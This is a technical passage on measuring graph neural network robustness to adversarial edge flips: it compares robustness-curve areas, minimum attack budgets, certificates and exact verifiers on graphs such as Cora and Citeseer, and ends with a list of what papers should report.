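Two models with the same area can behave very differently. Suppose a third model has 72% accuracy at every budget. It always leads the MLP by 12 points, so its area up to 15% is 180, the same as B's. At a budget of 2%, B would be more accurate, at 76.4%, but at 15% the third model would be six points ahead. For someone who expects an attacker to change 2% of the links, A is the best choice because it has 80% accuracy at that budget, even though its area is the smallest of the three.

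The ranking also depends on the MLP. If a better MLP reached 70% on the same graph, A's accuracy would fall to that level at a budget of 7% and B's at 10%. Their areas would then be 49 and 40, which puts A ahead. Two papers that tune their MLPs differently can therefore rank the same models differently, even if both report the same robustness curve for each model.

In Mujkanovic and colleagues' experiments on the graph they call Cora-ML, models with higher clean accuracy also had larger relative areas. They conclude that there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness to edge flips, though they allow that stronger future defences might show one. Part of this correlation comes from the measure. Raising A's whole curve by one point increases its area from 144 to about 156, even though the attacks reduce its accuracy by as much as before. A fairer test would compare clean accuracy with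 the drop in accuracy at a fixed budget.

Areas from different graphs are harder still to compare, because the same percentage of edges allows different numbers of flips per node.

### The smallest budget that succeeds

A reader can also choose an accuracy threshold and use the curves to find the budget at which A and B each fall to it. At a threshold of 75%, the budgets are 4.5% for A and 3.75% for B, so A looks more robust. At 70%, they are 7% for A and 10% for B, so B looks more robust. This measure needs no maximum budget, but someone has to choose the threshold.

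For a single target, the natural threshold is the point where the prediction becomes wrong. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* introduces an algorithm called MiBTack to search for the smallest successful attack on each node. MiBTack changes only links at the target and alternates between two steps:

1. It uses projected gradient steps to look for the most damaging flips within the current budget.
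2. It tests those flips on the model, then lowers the budget by at least one if they succeed and raises it by at least one if they fail.

The budget therefore moves back and forth around the point where the prediction changes, and the steps become smaller towards the end.

The researchers attacked 250 random test nodes in each of four graphs. The table shows the total number of flips against APPNP, a GNN that combines information from a larger neighbourhood than a two-layer GCN does. Polblogs is a network of political blogs.

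| Graph | PR-BCD, budget equal to degree | Nettack, repeated until it succeeds | MiBTack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 796 (10.0% of targets still correct) | 679 | 507 |
| Polblogs | 7,125 (13.2% still correct) | 5,739 | 5,494 |

PR-BCD made 57% more flips than MiBTack on Cora and still failed on a tenth of the targets. A budget equal to each target node's degree was more than some nodes needed and too little for others.

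Nettack also succeeded on every target in Cora, but it used an average of 2.7 flips, compared with 2.0 for MiBTack. Using only Nettack would have overestimated the average minimum number of flips by about a third. MiBTack's figures are also upper limits, since it may have missed smaller sets of flips that would succeed.

Minimum budgets contain all the information in a local robustness curve. Suppose five targets need 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 flips to be misclassified. The share still classified correctly is 100% with no flips, 60% with one, 40% with two, and 20% with three to seven. Adding the shares for each budget from zero to seven gives 3, which is also the average of the five minimum budgets. An average minimum budget is therefore the area under the local curve when it is drawn in steps, and like any such area, it doesn't show how accuracy changes from one budget to the next.

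The minimum budget found in an evasion attack may be too small for poisoning. MiBTack stops just after the prediction changes, and retraining the model can change it back. Requiring a wider lead for the wrong class made the attack succeed on more nodes after retraining, but it also took more edge flips.

### What to do with nodes that never change class

Some nodes' predictions do not change at any budget tested. In *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023) record the required budget for such a node as the maximum tested. This was 20 flips for direct attacks, which change the target's own links, and 50 for attacks that act through the target's neighbours.

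This rule affects averages. If the fifth target in the previous example never changed class, counting it at the maximum would give an average of 5.4 flips with a maximum of 20 and 11.4 with a maximum of 50. Leaving it out would give 1.75, which makes the model look weaker by excluding the prediction that was hardest to change. The median is two flips under either maximum, so it is the safer summary as long as fewer than half of the targets never change class.

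An average that includes such nodes is also hard to interpret as a bound. The attack can only overestimate the true minimum for a node it misleads, while the rule can underestimate the minimum for a node the attack doesn't mislead. These errors can cancel, or they can make the average too high or too low. It is better to record each surviving node as "more than 20" and report how many there are.

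Miller and colleagues mostly avoid a single average by reporting the budget needed for each attack success rate. In the example, one flip is enough for a success rate of 40%, two for 60% and three for 80%. The maximum affects only rates above 80%. But their published curves average five trials, so a node that survives in one trial can still affect the budget reported for a high success rate.

They used this measure to test whether choosing the labelled training nodes more carefully makes a GCN harder to attack. Their method, GreedyCover, tries to give every other node some labelled neighbours. It often raised the required budget by a factor of two to four compared with random training nodes, although random selection did better on PubMed. Direct attacks often needed only one or two flips, so a single extra flip can double the required budget.

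Miller and colleagues selected only targets that the model classified correctly on the clean graph. Including nodes that were already misclassified would lower the average in any minimum-budget measure, because those nodes need no flips.

They also draw an envelope, but over defences instead of attacks. At each success rate, it shows the largest budget that any of their classifiers required. That classifier can differ from one success rate to another, so no single classifier may be as robust as the envelope suggests.

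### Certificates give lower bounds

A certificate can use the same budget units as an attack, so both results can go on one plot. The share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Certified nodes with wrong predictions don't count, because certification guarantees only that a prediction won't change.

In an early certificate for edge flips, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, set two kinds of limit on a directed graph:

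- at most B changes in the whole graph
- at most bᵥ changes to the edges that start at each node v

For a GNN whose scores depend on PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits each node, the kind of limit determines how much the certificate can prove. If there are only per-node limits, an efficient algorithm finds the worst possible graph, so every prediction is either provably safe or provably open to attack. Adding the global limit makes the exact problem hard. An easier version can be solved instead, but it may overestimate the damage, so a node that fails this test may still be safe.

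A per-node limit of bᵥ = max(dᵥ − 11 + s, 0) doesn't correspond to a single percentage. Here dᵥ is the node's degree and s is the attack strength.

| Degree | Changes allowed at s = 5 | Changes allowed at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 20 | 14 | 19 |

At s = 5, an attacker can change 70% of the edges at a node with 20 edges but none at a node with five. At s = 10, the per-node limits add up to at least 5,421 changes, or 64% of the edges, in the version of Cora-ML used, which has 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges. The experiments protected some edges from change, but per-node limits can still allow far more changes in total than the usual global budget of 5%. As expected, adding a global limit increased the share of nodes that could be certified as robust.

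### Separate limits for additions and deletions

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) sets separate limits on added and deleted edges, both for the whole graph and for each node. It does the same for features, and can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls.

Separate limits on additions and deletions cannot be added together to give a combined budget. Suppose a certificate proves that a prediction survives up to three additions together with up to seven deletions. This allows ten changes in total, but the certificate does not cover four additions, so the largest combined budget it fully covers is three flips. To certify a budget of ten flips of any kind, a researcher would need to certify all eleven ways of dividing ten between additions and deletions.

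Many certificates cover only deletions, partly because additions are harder to handle. Deleting an edge far from a node cannot affect a two-layer GCN's prediction for that node, and Schuchardt and colleagues use this to rule out many changes. But if the attacker can add edges, any node can become a neighbour of any other, and the method loses its advantage. They regard additions as less relevant in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the attacks on citation networks, where most flips are additions.

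### How far exact verification reaches

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* tests budgets of up to 50 deletions for each node. The table gives the results for a three-layer GNN that sums information from neighbours, with a time limit of 300 seconds per node.

| Deletions allowed | Robust nodes in Cora (of 2,708) | Robust nodes in Citeseer (of 3,312) | Unsolved in Citeseer |
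|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,544 (93.9%) | 3,160 (95.4%) | 0 |
| 2 | 2,404 (88.8%) | 3,081 (93.0%) | 0 |
| 5 | 2,259 (83.4%) | 3,010 (90.9%) | 4 |
| 10 | 2,251 (83.1%) | 2,990 (90.3%) | 4 |
| 50 | 2,251 (83.1%) | 2,980 (90.0%) | 17 |

The share of Cora nodes that are robust hardly changes beyond a budget of five deletions, probably because many nodes have few edges close enough to affect them. A larger budget then gives the attacker no more useful edges to delete. The 83.1% at a budget of 50 deletions is therefore not evidence that the model could withstand 50 added links.

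These shares are also too high to be read as guarantees against every wrong class. To match an older program, the researchers checked only whether the predicted class could lose to one particular rival. Cora has seven classes, so the prediction for a node that passes this test may still change to one of the other five.

Their program can also handle additions, but those tests allowed only one randomly chosen new link into each node. Ten additions from such a short list make a much weaker attack than ten chosen from the whole graph. Even so, for a GNN that takes the maximum over neighbours, the program left 152 nodes in Citeseer unsolved at a budget of ten, compared with two at a budget of one.

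*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) uses a corresponding measure for certificates, a node's robustness radius, which is the largest global budget at which its prediction is safe. The smallest successful attack needs exactly one more flip than the radius. If an attack succeeds with four flips and a verifier proves that two are safe, the radius is two or three.

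The verifier RobLight fixes one edge at a time as present or absent. After each step, it calculates the highest and lowest scores each class could still receive, and it stops exploring the branch if these already determine the answer. In the worst case, the work still doubles with each additional edge the attacker may change, which is why checking a long list of possible additions takes so much computation.

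### Certificates for poisoning

Poisoning certificates are harder to obtain because each altered graph leads to a different trained model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the edges into groups, trains a separate GNN on each group and combines their predictions by vote. One edge flip affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 35 of 51 models vote for a class and the runner-up has ten votes, 12 flips cannot change the prediction, since they would leave at worst 23 votes against 22.

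A certificate of this kind can cover at most half as many flips as there are groups. On the largest component of Cora-ML, a budget of 5% of the edges is 399 flips, so a certificate would need about 800 groups. Beyond roughly 50 groups, however, each group has almost no edges left, and its GNN performs about as well as a model that uses no edges. Gosch and colleagues add predicted edges to the groups to reduce this problem.

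Their budget counts edge flips, as is usual, but their certificate can also cover changed training labels. A limit of 12 then applies to the total number of changes, such as five changed labels and seven edge flips.

### Bracketing the true value

An attack and a certificate at the same budget place the true accuracy between two values. The figures in this table are invented.

| Budget (flips) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the best attack | Unknown |
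|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 5 | 66% | 76% | 10 points |
| 10 | 52% | 71% | 19 points |
| 25 | 20% | 58% | 38 points |

The table also bounds the budget needed to reduce accuracy below 60%. An attack with 25 flips does so, but five flips are not enough because the certificate guarantees an accuracy of at least 66% at that budget. The smallest sufficient budget is therefore between six and 25 flips.

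The gap grows if the attack misses damaging flips or the certificate allows for damage that no real graph could cause. Schuchardt and colleagues, for instance, speed up their calculation by letting the imagined attacker partially change an edge. This still gives a valid lower bound, but it may be lower than necessary.

A wide gap can also come from certifying nodes one at a time. Suppose ten nodes are far apart, and an attacker needs five flips to make the model misclassify any one of them. With a global budget of five, the attacker can succeed on only one node, so the true accuracy under attack is 90%. But no node is safe against five flips, so counting individual certificates gives a lower bound of 0%.

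Schuchardt and colleagues avoid this by requiring a single altered graph for all nodes. On Citeseer, their method increased the average certifiable radius from 7 to 352. These radii are measured in deleted features, not edge flips, so they can't be put on the same plot as results for a typical structure attack.

The average certifiable radius also needs some care. If ω(r) is the share of nodes certified at budget r, the formula is

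r̄ = Σ r ω(r) / Σ ω(r).

The average radius r̄ stays the same when every certified share ω(r) is multiplied by the same factor. For example, a certificate that covers 80% of the nodes at every budget from zero to ten has an average radius of five, and so does one that covers only 8% at each of those budgets. Plotting the certified share against the budget shows the difference.

A certificate and an attack give lower and upper bounds on the same true value only if they concern the same model and the same set of allowed graphs. A certificate for ten edge deletions gives no lower bound for an attack that adds ten edges. Randomised smoothing produces a different model, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and returns the most common answer. Its certificate holds with high probability for that vote but does not cover the original GNN, so attack results for the original GNN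 can't supply the upper bound.

### What a paper has to report

For readers to convert a budget and compare results, a paper has to state:

- the maximum number of flips as a whole number, and whether one flip changes an undirected edge or a single direction
- the number of nodes and edges in the exact graph under attack, after any preprocessing
- the number of targets, how the experimenters chose them, and whether they shared one altered graph
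- the allowed operations, including any limits per node and any edges the attacker could not touch
- the accuracy at every budget tested, including zero

For local attacks, the paper should also give each target's degree and the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded, and clearly mark the targets on which it failed.

A reader who knows the number of edges, nodes and targets can convert the budget into a share of the edges or into flips per node or per target. If the experimenters used a greedy attack and published its flips in order, the reader can also retest the model at any smaller budget.
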